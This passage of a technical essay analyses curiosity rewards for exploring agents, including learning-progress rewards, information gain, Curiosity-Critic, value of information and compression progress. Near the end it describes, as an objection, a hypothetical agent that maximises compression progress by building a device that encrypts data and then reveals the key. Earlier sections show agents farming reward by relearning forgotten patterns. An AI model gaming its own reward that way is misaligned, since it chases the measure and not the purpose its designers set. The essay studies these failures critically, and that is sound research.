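The paper also proves a link between this reward and information gain. Let $D$ be the new data, $\theta$ the dynamics model's parameters and $G$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs about $\theta$ after and before seeing $D$. By Bayes' rule,

$$G = \mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[\log p(D\mid\theta)] - \log p(D)$$

The proof assumes that $\log p(D\mid\theta)$ equals $-c\log \mathrm{MSE}(\theta)$ plus a constant, where MSE is the mean squared error and $c$ is positive. It idealises the reward as the average log error under the old beliefs minus the log error of the best-fitting parameters $\theta_D$. Multiplied by $c$, this becomes

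$$c\,r = \log p(D\mid\theta_D) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[\log p(D\mid\theta)]$$

The best fit is at least as good as the average fit under the new beliefs, so the reward's first term is at least as large as the first term of $G$. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so $\log p(D)$ is at least as large as the term subtracted in the reward. Together, these two inequalities give $r \ge G/c$. The reward is zero when the gain is zero, and under a mild extra condition the gain is zero when the reward is zero.

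A large information gain guarantees a large reward, but a small gain may also earn a large reward, so the less informative of two observations may earn more. This relationship is weaker than the paper's description of the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain.

More importantly, the analysis assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step and equally strong everywhere. A television is a place with more noise than its surroundings, so the last assumption fails in the situation the method is meant to handle. The theorem also averages over all the parameter values the agent considers possible, whereas the error model averages a single network's errors. The paper acknowledges that its theorems are hard to extend beyond Gaussian noise and relies on experiments for other kinds of noise.

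A second theorem is meant to show why the method needs an error model and not just a saved copy of the old dynamics model. According to the theorem, comparing with one particular set of old parameters can give a negative reward even when the gain is positive. But this requires old parameters that fit the data better than $\theta_D$, and none exist if $\theta_D$ is the best fit, as the paper recommends. A saved copy even has an advantage on static, because the old and new models are scored on the same random picture and their errors cancel exactly if their forecasts agree.

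### How it did in tests

The comparison included Pathak's module, ensembles, random network distillation, aleatoric mapping agents and two methods that reward the agent for observations unlike those in memory. One of these two, EDT, measures the difference in steps, much as episodic curiosity does. On the pairs of handwritten digits, EDT's reward stayed higher for the random pairs to the end.

The main test of pure exploration was a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 states. In one version, a wall of the middle room showed new random pixels at every step. In another, the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most states in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs over ten runs. Without noise, EDT visited the most, 1,276, but this was practically a tie, since the paper's overall average implies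 about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring. Across all three versions, Learning Progress Monitoring led the next-best method by 7.6%. But it visited more states with noise than without, which suggests that chance or incidental features of the maze changed the scores by about as much as that lead.

In MountainCar, noise reduced the ensemble's coverage by a third. Learning Progress Monitoring's coverage fell only from 76.5% to 67.0%, while that of Pathak's module fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 6 percentage points more than the ensemble, a difference of less than one standard error over five runs. Without noise, the ensemble, Pathak's module and both memory-based methods all had higher coverage than Learning Progress Monitoring. The evidence that noise hurts Learning Progress Monitoring less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it explores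 better.

The researchers also ran three Atari games with outside reward, each with and without random photographs on the idle actions. Learning Progress Monitoring scored highest in four of the six settings. The photographs cut its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and left it almost unchanged in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME, a memory-based method, scored highest in *Space Invaders* without the photographs, but its score fell to zero with them.

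### Subtracting a learned floor

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) object that both of Schmidhuber's rewards depend only on the current observation. Training a network on one place can worsen its predictions elsewhere, so they want to reward each update for its effect on the errors at every place visited so far. Computing this directly would require rerunning the world model on the agent's whole history at every step.

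Without discounting, the sum simplifies. Consider a single visit. Every later update changes the model's error on what the agent observed there, and when these changes are added up, the intermediate errors cancel in pairs. What remains is the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training:

$$r_t = e_t - e_t^{\text{final}}$$

The final error is unknown during training, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic learns to predict the world model's error on the current observation just after the model has trained on that observation.

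Setting the final error to zero gives Schmidhuber's first design. Replacing it with the error just after the update gives what Bhaskara and Wang call "Curiosity V2", a one-step version of his second design. Schmidhuber's own formula for the second design differs in an important way, because it compared two estimates from the confidence module rather than two raw errors.

Curiosity-Critic subtracts the expected error from the actual error, which is the reverse of what Learning Progress Monitoring does. It rewards error that looks removable, whether or not the agent is currently removing it, so it is closer to an aleatoric mapping agent than to a pure progress reward.

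Bhaskara and Wang tested it on a 30 by 30 grid of cells. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and neighbouring cells have shifted copies of that pattern. Each cell in the right half shows 200 new random bits on every visit. Even the best forecast is off by 0.5 on every random bit, so the average error over the whole pattern cannot fall below $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} \approx 7.07$. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and moves at random 30% of the time. The table gives the world model's average error on the learnable cells in the left half after 35,000 steps, over five runs with standard deviations. It also gives the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent in those cells.

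| Reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 2.35 (± 0.38) | 42.6% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 (± 0.15) | about 0% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 (± 0.40) | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 (± 0.79) | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation, on the pixels | 6.84 (± 0.21) | 1.3% |
| Random network distillation, on the cell's position | 2.22 (± 0.11) | 52.8% |
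| Curiosity-Critic, lookup table | 1.91 (± 0.07) | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 (± 0.08) | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true floor | 1.74 (± 0.06) | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the left half. Random network distillation failed the same way when given the pixels, which supports the argument that static is always new to it. The critic's estimate for noisy cells came within 5% of 7.07 after 400 steps. With the neural critic, the world model's error dropped below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for the best method without a critic.

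The one-step agent did worse than random movement, and Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the unreliability of a single measurement. A bias in the measurement is at least as likely a cause. Suppose the forecast for a random pixel is 0.5 and the pixel turns out white (1). One update moves the forecast to, say, 0.6, and the error on that pixel falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The agent receives a reward of 0.1, but the new forecast is no better than the old one because the next pixel is unrelated. The agent can therefore collect a reward every time it visits the static. Schmidhuber's confidence module avoids this because it learns from errors on observations that the model has not yet trained on.

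Time spent in the learnable half does not explain the final errors. The agent with visit counts spent more of its last steps there than the random walker, yet its world model was far worse. The agent with the lookup table spent as little time there as the one-step agent, yet its world model was much better. Which cells an agent visits and in what order probably matters too, because this world model trains on one observation at a time and can lose what it learned earlier.

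The grid is also an easy test. All the noisy cells are on one side and have the same error floor, so a critic that knows the row and column has little to learn. The comparison did not include ensembles, aleatoric mapping agents or Learning Progress Monitoring.

A random bit is also a favourable case because a forecast of 0.5 is always wrong by the same amount, so a correct critic gives a reward of exactly zero. With most noise, the error varies. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, a correct critic gives the same rewards as a correct variance did, −0.125 on heads and 0.375 on tails, which average to zero. But Bhaskara and Wang replace negative rewards with zero because they attribute them to poor estimates. With that rule, the coin gives an average reward of 0.094 per flip indefinitely, even though the critic is exactly right.

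### A small difference between noisy quantities

*Subjective functions* (2025) identifies noisy sensory errors as the main challenge for progress rewards. Suppose a model's average error falls by 0.0001 with each update, while its errors on individual observations have a standard deviation of 0.1. An agent that compares its average error before and after one update needs about two million observations on each side to reduce the standard deviation of the measured difference to 0.0001. Over 2,000 updates, the average error falls by 0.2, which is larger than the standard deviation of 0.14 for the difference between two single observations.

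Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, therefore smoothed the errors. Their robot compared two averages of roughly 25 errors each, taken 15 visits apart. If the errors are independent and the model is not improving, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation about a fifth of that of a single error, compared with 1.4 times for the difference between two single errors.

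Oudeyer and colleagues also found a false signal that smoothing does not remove. If a robot stops trying to grip an object, where its prediction error is 0.5, and starts watching something predictable, where its error is 0.1, its recent error falls by 0.4 although it has learned nothing. A robot rewarded for this drop would keep switching between activities. To avoid this, they had their robot group similar situations into regions and track errors separately in each. On a baby's play mat, a robot with this system started with situations that were easy to learn and moved on to harder ones, while avoiding those where it could learn nothing.

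Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) studied the choice of time span directly in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*. Their agent sat in the middle of a virtual room and turned to watch spheres in the four corners. Some spheres stood still, swung back and forth or moved at random, while others behaved like living things, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo. The agent's reward was the difference in error between an old and a new version of its world model on the same observation.

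When the old version was one update behind, it was often too similar to the current one for the difference to guide the agent. For seven of the eight lifelike behaviours, the agent watched them about as much as an agent turning at random did. Kim and colleagues then used a running average of past versions that keeps 99.95% of itself at each update, so it reaches back roughly 2,000 updates. This agent preferred the lifelike spheres in every case. In a room with three random spheres and one lifelike behaviour, it never became fixated on the random spheres. Agents rewarded for prediction error became fixated on the random spheres for all eight behaviours, agents with an ensemble of three networks for seven, and agents with random network distillation for four.

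In that room, the running average raised the world model's final performance to 13.8 times that of random turning, averaged over the behaviours, compared with 2.5 times for the one-update version. These figures probably overstate how well the methods work, since they come from the best five of ten runs. The agent also received the spheres' positions directly instead of having to find them in an image. A drawback of a long time span is that the agent keeps earning reward for a while after learning has stopped, because the old average still looks worse than the new model.

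Other designs measure an agent's progress at a skill, such as reaching a chosen goal, so they don't have to compare noisy forecasts of raw observations. The agent needs a set of goals or skills to practise.

### Before learning starts, and after forgetting

If a network can pick up a pattern's rule only after a thousand visits, its error on the pattern stays as flat until then as its error on static, so a progress reward is the same for both. Kim and colleagues warn that an agent with a short time span may give up on hard material for this reason. In Curiosity-Critic, the critic's estimate of the error floor for learnable cells rose during about the first 500 steps, because one update still left a large error on those cells. An estimate that is too high removes the reward for learning, as it does in an aleatoric mapping agent.

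The critic recovered because the world model improved anyway. Random moves kept bringing the agent back to the learnable half, and what the model learned in one cell helped it in the next. In a large environment, an agent may rarely reach a place where it can learn by chance alone. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reward from Learning Progress Monitoring faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then jumped after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new region. The reward could guide exploration of that region only after the agent had entered it.

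Schmidhuber intended the agent to start with easy material. This works well when the easy material prepares the network for the hard material, as it seems to have done for the robot on the play mat. If the easy material doesn't prepare it, the agent has no more reason to return to the hard pattern than to the static.

Forgetting causes the opposite problem, where the agent is rewarded for progress that leaves it no better off. Suppose an agent has reduced its error on a pattern to 0.1. It then practises something else, which changes the same network and raises the error on the first pattern to 0.3. When the agent relearns that pattern, the one-step reward counts the fall from 0.3 to 0.1, but it never counted the rise, which happened during the other practice. If learning each of two patterns overwrites the other, the agent could therefore collect rewards indefinitely by alternating between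 them.

Schmidhuber's formula is safer because it counts increases in error as well as decreases. When the agent returns, its error of 0.3 is above the module's estimate of 0.1, so the reward is negative at first, and the later gains only cancel that loss. This protection requires a module that retains the agent's earlier error level. In the maze, the error model of Learning Progress Monitoring trained on a queue of only 100 errors, so it might forget that level just as the agent forgets the pattern. Replacing negative rewards with zero removes the protection.

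Curiosity-Critic deliberately rewards the agent for returning to a pattern it has forgotten, because the method is designed to keep error low everywhere the agent has been. Relearning serves that aim as long as the network has enough capacity for all the patterns. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor so that learning in one region could not damage predictions in another.

The list of random digits becomes attractive again under these conditions. An agent that reads only new digits makes no lasting progress, because each one is as hard to predict as the last. But if it rereads a page, its network can memorise the digits, and its errors fall. If the network is too small to hold two pages at once and the reward ignores forgetting, the agent could keep relearning each page in turn for as long as it runs.

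## Data sources that always have more to teach

If one of an agent's hypotheses gives exactly the right odds for static, the static stops attracting the agent once that hypothesis has all the weight, because nothing is left to learn. If the agent has to learn the odds from scratch, the information it expects to gain shrinks with every observation but never reaches zero. With enough separate odds to learn, that gain can stay larger than what any useful experiment offers.

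### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability $p$, and the agent starts by considering every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each of its hypotheses describes a random coin, so it represents the randomness correctly from the start. Write $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the entropy of a flip with bias $p$. The agent's first forecast is 1/2, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The expected noise is the average of $h(p)$ over all the biases:

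$$\int_0^1 h(p)\,dp = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.721 \text{ bits}$$

The first flip therefore has an expected gain of 0.279 bits.

After $n$ flips with $k$ heads, the agent's forecast for heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. At the start it considered every value of $k$ from 0 to $n$ equally likely, so the gain it could expect from flip $n+1$ was

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} h\!\left(\frac{k+1}{n+2}\right) - \frac{1}{2\ln 2}$$

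The noise term stays at 0.721 bits because the agent expects its estimate of the coin's noise not to change on average. For the second flip, the forecast probability of heads is 1/3 or 2/3, and the gain is $0.918 - 0.721 = 0.197$ bits. For the 101st flip, the gain is 0.0070 bits.

A short calculation shows how fast the gain falls. The expected gain is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true coin's forecast and the agent's, and for a small error $\delta$ this is about $\delta^2 / (2\ln 2 \cdot p(1-p))$. After $n$ flips the average squared error is about $p(1-p)/n$. The factors of $p(1-p)$ cancel and leave

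$$\text{gain}_n \approx \frac{1}{2n\ln 2} \approx \frac{0.72}{n}$$

The sum of $1/n$ grows logarithmically, so the total information gained grows like $\tfrac12\log_2 n$. The exact total is about 0.6 bits lower: 2.7 bits after 100 flips and 9.4 bits after a million. It has no upper limit, because a continuous range of biases has no finite prior entropy. But the agent has to double its number of flips to gain each further half bit.

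Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) derived the general rule in *Predictability, complexity and learning*. They measured predictive information, which is how much information the past of a data stream gives an observer about its future. For a source with a fixed set of $K$ unknown parameters, this equals the information gained about the parameters, and it grows like $\tfrac{K}{2}\log_2 N$ after $N$ observations. Its share of all the information the observer takes in shrinks toward zero, which they describe as a law of diminishing returns. A hundred flips of the coin contain about 75 bits of entropy, of which 2.7 are about the bias. After a million flips, the share is about one part in 77,000.

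A single coin is therefore a weak trap. After 100 flips, any experiment that offers a hundredth of a bit is more attractive.

### A million coins at once

If a screen of a million black-or-white pixels replaces the coin, and each pixel has its own unknown bias, the gains add up across the pixels. After 100 frames, the next frame still has an expected gain of about 7,000 bits, while the answer to an important yes-or-no question gives at most 1 bit. The expected gain per frame falls below 1 bit only after about 720,000 frames, or nearly seven hours at 30 frames a second.

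The entropy of the 101st frame is about 728,000 bits, and the agent correctly dismisses 99% of it as noise. The remaining 1% is real knowledge about the pixels, and it improves the agent's predictions of later frames.

The agent keeps watching because there are so many separate things to learn. If all the pixels shared one unknown bias, the first frame would be a million flips of the same coin and would yield 9.4 bits. The second would add half a bit, and the 101st only 0.007. The agent's prior can also make it lose interest. If the pixels are all fair, and the agent gave that possibility a probability of 1/2 from the start, the second frame would convince it that they are, because a pixel with an unknown bias repeats its first colour two times in three and a fair one repeats it half the time. An agent without that hypothesis will keep studying the same fair pixels for hours. An agent may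 also be able to build such a screen itself.

### Richer sources and changing ones

An agent's learning slows down less with some sources than with a coin. Suppose an agent draws measurements from an unknown distribution and assumes only that the distribution is smooth. It makes out the rough shape first and finer detail as measurements accumulate, so the number of things it is learning grows with the data. Bialek and colleagues calculated that the total gain from $N$ measurements grows like $\sqrt{N}$. The table compares this source with the others. For this source, it uses their approximate formula, with the smoothness scale set equal to the range of the measurements. One observation of a screen is one frame.

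| Source | Total gain after 100 observations (bits) | After a million | From the next observation after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin of unknown bias | 2.7 | 9.4 | 0.007 |
| Unknown smooth distribution | 7.2 | 721 | 0.036 |
| Million pixels, one shared bias | 12.7 | 19.3 | 0.007 |
| Million pixels, separate biases | 2.7 million | 9.4 million | 7,000 |
| Unread list of random digits | 332 | 3.3 million | 3.32 |

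Written language seems to be a source of the richer kind. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* cites Claude Shannon's experiment, in which people guessed the next letter of an English text, and later analyses of large collections of text. All of them show growth faster than a logarithm. So an inexhaustible source can be well worth studying.

At the far end of the scale, the gain grows in proportion to the number of observations, but nothing the agent learns helps it predict the next one. The list of random digits is an example, with zero predictive information.

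A source can also stay informative because it changes. Suppose every pixel on the screen gets a new random bias every 100 frames, and the agent knows the schedule. The agent then gains 2.7 million bits per cycle forever, an average of 27,000 bits per frame. Caron and colleagues proved that information-gain rewards fade to zero, but they assumed that the environment's rules stay fixed.

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example with two coins, where heads pays a dollar and tails pays nothing. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and before each new toss there is a 99% chance that someone swaps it for another from the bag. Tossing the second coin shows which kind it was, but that knowledge is almost always out of date by the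 next toss. Always tossing the first coin earns 99 cents per toss on average. Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis, picks the second coin about half the time and earns at most 75 cents.

An agent that seeks information about which coin is on the table does worse still. The second coin gives the same result as the previous toss with probability $0.01 + 0.99/2 = 0.505$, so each toss has an entropy of 0.9999 bits. Every hypothesis about the current coin is deterministic, so all of this entropy counts as information gain. Yet the agent could describe the same tosses as a random sequence in which each result repeats with probability 0.505. It already knows that rule, so under this description the tosses are pure noise. As with AIXI's prior, whether the agent ever stops depends on the description the designer chooses.

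Liu and colleagues use the term "information durability" for how much an observation affects beliefs about later rewards. Their algorithm, predictive sampling, draws a plausible sequence of future rewards and calculates what reward it should expect now if that sequence were true. The second coin's future rewards give almost no information about the coin on the table, so the estimate stays near 50 cents and the algorithm always tosses the first coin.

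The best action may rarely change even when the environment changes quickly. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, simulated a website choosing between two versions of a page. Shocks that affected both versions equally caused large swings in their performance, but the better version changed only five times in 1,000 periods. The speed of these shared shocks barely affected how well the learning algorithms did, and an agent that tracked every shock would be collecting information it could never use. Min and Russo proved that the loss per period depends on how unpredictably the best action changes, and describing those changes can take far fewer bits than describing the whole environment.

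### Rules the agent cannot find

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of bits that look random. If the seed has 128 bits, an agent with unlimited computing power can gain at most 128 bits of information from the stream, however long it is. After that, the agent can work out the seed and predict the rest.

No real agent can try $2^{128}$ seeds. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that for an observer whose computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the stream, the output of a secure generator has almost as much entropy as true coin flips and almost no structure to learn. Such an observer can do no better than treat the stream as noise. An aleatoric mapping agent, or one rewarded for learning progress, would therefore give up on the stream. It would lose very little, because it would miss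 only the seed.

The digits of $\pi$ are a harder case. An ideal reasoner could compute all of them, so it would gain nothing by looking them up. An agent that doesn't know the rule gains 3.32 bits from each digit in a printed table, as it would from random digits, and its forecasts don't improve. If it gives up, it misses a short rule that explains the entire table.

No general test exists for whether a sequence has a rule, so an agent can't always check before deciding to leave. The natural measure of how patternless a sequence is is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, and no algorithm can compute this for every sequence. An agent can show that a pattern exists by finding a short program that prints the sequence, but to show that there is no pattern, it would have to rule out every short program, including those that run for an extremely long time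 with no sign of whether they will ever stop.

Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that makes the obstacle precise. For any system of proof, there is a number $L$ such that no proof shows any particular sequence to have a complexity above $L$, even though nearly all long sequences do. To see why, suppose a program goes through all possible proofs until it finds one that some sequence has a complexity above 2,000 bits, and then prints that sequence. The program might take 1,000 bits, plus about 20 to write down the number 2,000. If it found such a proof, the sequence it printed would have a complexity of at most about 1,020 bits, so the proof would be wrong. A sound system therefore contains no such proof. Finzi and colleagues say that $L$ is at most a few thousand on typical machines.

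An agent can be statistically confident that a sequence has no useful pattern if it knows where the sequence came from. Fewer than one sequence in a million has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself, so the output of a real coin almost certainly has no useful pattern. If the source is unknown, any rule for when to quit will sometimes make the agent abandon a sequence that has a pattern, like the digits of $\pi$, or else keep working on one that has none.

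### Laws and grains of sand

On a hypothetical beach, each grain of sand is either dark or light, in an unknown proportion. An agent that looks at a grain learns its colour for certain, so there is no noise. If the agent initially considers every proportion equally likely, the first grain provides 1 bit of information, of which 0.279 bits are about the proportion and 0.721 bits are about that grain alone.

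These are the coin's numbers again. What counted as noise for the coin is now a fact about a grain, because the grain goes on existing and the agent has a hypothesis about it. In general, if each hypothesis combines a law with a set of particular facts, the expected gain splits in two:

$$I(e;\text{law and facts}) = I(e;\text{law}) + I(e;\text{facts} \mid \text{law})$$

After 100 grains, the first term has fallen to 0.007 bits, while the second is still 0.721 bits. An agent that values both will keep inspecting grains until it has seen the whole beach, long after a more precise estimate of the proportion of dark grains would be useful.

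A designer could reward only the first term. Predictive information partly achieves this, since it excludes random digits that don't help predict later ones. But a grain's colour does predict what the agent will see if it looks at the same grain again. Whether that colour counts depends on which future observations matter, and someone has to specify those, just as Bickford Smith's group had to specify a range of inputs.

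Finzi and colleagues separate the two in another way, with a measure called epiplexity. It is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a limit on computing time, excluding the random details that must be supplied to the program separately. Configuration files full of random passwords score low, for example, and the inner workings of an algorithm score higher. A rough estimate is the area under a network's loss curve above its final loss, which is close to the sum of Curiosity-Critic's rewards. By that estimate, learning the separate biases of the million pixels for 100 frames counts as about 2 million bits of structure. Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

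Preferring laws to facts would also be wrong in many situations. A doctor needs to know a patient's blood group, not just how common each group is in the population. The screen's biases are laws too, a million small ones, but nobody needs them. The remaining proposals are therefore based on what the agent would do with the information, regardless of its kind.

### What a decision needs

Suppose an agent has already seen 100 frames of the million-pixel screen. At each step, it can use an old remedy that always earns 0.6, use a new remedy, or watch another frame, which earns nothing. The new remedy either always earns 1 or always earns 0, with equal probability.

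Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information compares the most the agent can expect to earn with the information and without it. Without knowing whether the new remedy works, the agent does best with the old one and earns 0.6. If it knew, it would earn 1 in half the cases and 0.6 in the other half, for an average of 0.8. The knowledge is therefore worth 0.2 per step. Trying the new remedy once lowers the agent's expected earnings by only 0.1, so a single later step is enough to justify the trial. The 7,000 bits from the screen are worth nothing, since no frame would change which remedy the agent should use.

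*Exploration Potential* (2016) uses a similar idea to measure how much an agent has left to learn. For each hypothesis, it takes the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and measures how far the agent's estimate of the policy's value is from its true value under that hypothesis. It then averages these errors using the hypotheses' weights. In the example, the agent values the new remedy at 0.5, but its true value is 1 if the remedy works. The error is 0.5 and that hypothesis has a weight of 1/2, so the exploration potential is 0.25. It drops to zero after one trial of the remedy, but stays the same however many frames the agent sees.

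An agent that has to plan a long series of observations usually cannot compute the full value of information, because the number of possible futures grows too fast. A common shortcut, the knowledge gradient, considers only how much the next observation would improve the agent's choice. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example of how this can fail. One action is known to succeed half the time. The other has a success rate of 75% with probability 1/4, and 25% with probability 3/4. A single success with the second action raises the chance that it is the better one from 1/4 to 1/2, which only makes the two actions equally attractive, so one observation has no value by this measure. The agent therefore never tries the second action, even though two successes in a row would justify switching to it.

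Their own method, information-directed sampling, gives credit for any change in the agent's beliefs about which action is best. In this example one observation brings 0.143 bits of that information. At each step, the method picks the action, or the random mixture of actions, with the lowest ratio

$$\Psi = \frac{\Delta^2}{g}$$

where $\Delta$ is how much reward the agent expects to lose at this step compared with the best action, and $g$ is the expected information gain about which action is best. With the two remedies, an agent that knew which was better would earn 0.8 on average. Trying the new remedy loses 0.3 and brings 1 bit, for a ratio of 0.09. The old remedy and the screen bring no information about the best action, so their ratios are infinite. The agent tries the new remedy, and from then on it uses whichever one is better.

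It matters a great deal that $g$ counts only information about the best action. Russo and Van Roy compare their method with an agent that maximises expected reward plus $\lambda$ times its information gain about everything. This agent prefers the new remedy to the old one only if $0.5 + \lambda > 0.6$, so $\lambda$ must exceed 0.1. With $\lambda$ just above 0.1, the next frame of the screen is worth about 700, and the agent will watch roughly 120,000 frames before it tries the new remedy. With a smaller $\lambda$, it may leave the screen sooner, but it then settles for the old remedy and never finds out whether the new one works.

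In Russo and Van Roy's example, a shop can display any selection of its $n$ products, and the customer picks her favourite from the display and reports how much she likes it. Her favourite product is worth 1 to her, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, but the shop doesn't know the order. Displaying everything is always best. The agent that values all information displays everything once, learns her favourite, and then removes it from the display to find out her second choice. With 1,000 products and information valued at $\lambda = 0.2$ per bit, it keeps removing products until round 970, when the customer is getting products worth about a thousandth as much to her as her favourite. Information-directed sampling displays everything every time, because the best display doesn't depend on the rest of her ranking.

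The method requires a known reward function and a list of possible actions, since the best action is undefined without them. It also requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate enough for it to identify which observations are relevant to the choice.

### Choosing something easier to learn

Restricting the agent to information about the best action doesn't help if finding that action takes too much information. In *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) describe a related problem they call "the curse of curiosity". Fully identifying a rich environment may take an enormous or even infinite number of bits.

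Sometimes an agent should accept this and never stop exploring. Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, describe a game in which a student guesses the opening digits of $\pi$, and longer correct guesses pay more. Their formal version uses an unknown sequence of whole numbers. With one choice of settings, naming the first $k$ numbers correctly pays $2^k$, a wrong guess of length $k$ costs $2^{k-1}$, and the best guess at the next number is right one time in four. An agent that knows $k$ numbers can repeat them for a payment of $2^k$. If it tries for one more, it expects to lose

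$$\tfrac34 \cdot 2^k - \tfrac14 \cdot 2^{k+1} = \tfrac14 \cdot 2^k$$

on that guess, but a success doubles what it can earn at every later step. Arumugam and colleagues proved that an agent that stops exploring is never optimal in this game, and neither is one that always explores. They conjecture that with these settings, the best agent with a long future explores half the time. The sequence is as inexhaustible as the list of random digits, and the only important difference is that each new number pays.

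When the payoff doesn't keep growing, the agent can aim lower. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the agent choose its own learning target, an action $\tilde A$ that may be worse than the best action $A^*$ but takes less information to identify. The agent picks the target that minimises

$$I(\mathcal{E};\tilde A) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar r(A^*) - \bar r(\tilde A))^2\big]$$

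The first term is the number of bits about the environment $\mathcal{E}$ that the target requires. The second is the expected squared loss of reward, where $\bar r$ is an action's average reward. The designer sets $\beta$, which determines how many bits are worth gathering to avoid a given loss. The formula comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how much one can compress a message if some errors are acceptable.

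Suppose there are 1,024 remedies, of which one earns 1 and the rest earn 0.9. Finding the best one takes 10 bits, and settling for any other loses 0.1, or 0.01 when squared. The ideal target picks the best remedy with probability $1/(1 + 1023 \cdot 2^{-0.01\beta})$ and otherwise picks one of the others at random:

| $\beta$ | Chance that the target is the best remedy | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
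| 500 | 3% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | nearly 10 |

With $\beta = 500$, the agent in effect takes any remedy and uses it. For any value of $\beta$, the target never includes the pixels on the screen, because no remedy's reward depends on them.

The algorithm recomputes the target at each step as the agent's beliefs change. Arumugam and Van Roy proved that the total information the agent can expect to gather about its successive targets over its lifetime is never more than it would need to identify the best action. In simulations with many independent options, the agent settled for a good enough option when $\beta$ was small, and with some larger values it found the best option faster than Thompson sampling did. A changing target can also break a hard problem into steps. *Exploration Unbound* reports that in a version of the $\pi$ game with only two digits to find, Thompson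 sampling needs up to 90 guesses because it tries whole pairs, while an agent that aims for one digit and then the other needs at most 20.

The designer has to choose $\beta$ as well as the reward function. If $\beta$ is too high, the agent pursues 10 bits of information to gain a tenth of a point, and if it is too low, the agent hardly learns.

An agent whose only goal is to gain information can't calculate any of these quantities, because it has no reward function. Even an agent with a reward function can count only the uses of information that its model already contains. For example, the agent with two remedies would assign no value to an experiment that showed how to make a third, unless making a third was already an action it was considering.

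## Curiosity as a final goal, and the agent that manufactures its own data

Several people have proposed information-seeking as the main goal of an advanced AI system, with no other reward to indicate which information is useful. A capable agent with that goal could build a source that scores highly on its measure of information, as well as choose among the sources it finds.

### Bits saved

Schmidhuber's broadest version of curiosity rewards compression progress, which is the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a shorter description of what it has observed. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, has the agent store its whole history $h$ and keep improving its compressor $p$, a program that reproduces the history from a shorter description. Write $C(p,h)$ for the number of bits this description takes. The reward for replacing one compressor with the next is

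$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

The formula scores both compressors on the same history, so the agent gets no reward for merely switching to easier data. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) add that $C$ must include the length of the agent's model. Measures of learning progress and information gain usually omit this length.

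Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 falling objects at 20 bits each, or 20,000 bits, and then discovers a law of gravity that takes 500 bits to write down and leaves 5 bits of measurement error per object. The new description takes 5,500 bits, so the agent's reward is the 14,500 bits saved. Recording another thousand falls adds 5,000 bits of measurement error and brings no reward. The agent also gets no reward from a dark room, whose description is already short, or from static, whose description never gets shorter.

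Schmidhuber claims that this one drive explains much of science and art. He calls an observation beautiful if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. A song heard ten times in a row is too predictable to be interesting, and one with an unfamiliar rhythm seems too arbitrary. Scientists and artists both look for data with regularities that nobody has noticed, but the scientist can state the regularity afterwards. In his account, jokes work by suddenly connecting familiar ideas so that the whole becomes simpler.

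The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, and Schmidhuber proposes experiments that would ask people whether their enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest. The New Atlantis (2009), in a live account of his talk at that year's Singularity Summit, objected that much creative work adds detail instead of simplifying, and that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting, not the equations that might lie behind it. Schmidhuber could answer that the viewer's progress matters, not the length of the final description. But his theory lets every observer have a different compressor, so it can accommodate almost any taste.

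### The encryption device

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, was in the audience and raised a different objection. He said an agent that wanted compression progress above all would build a device that encrypts a regular stream of data and then reveals the key.

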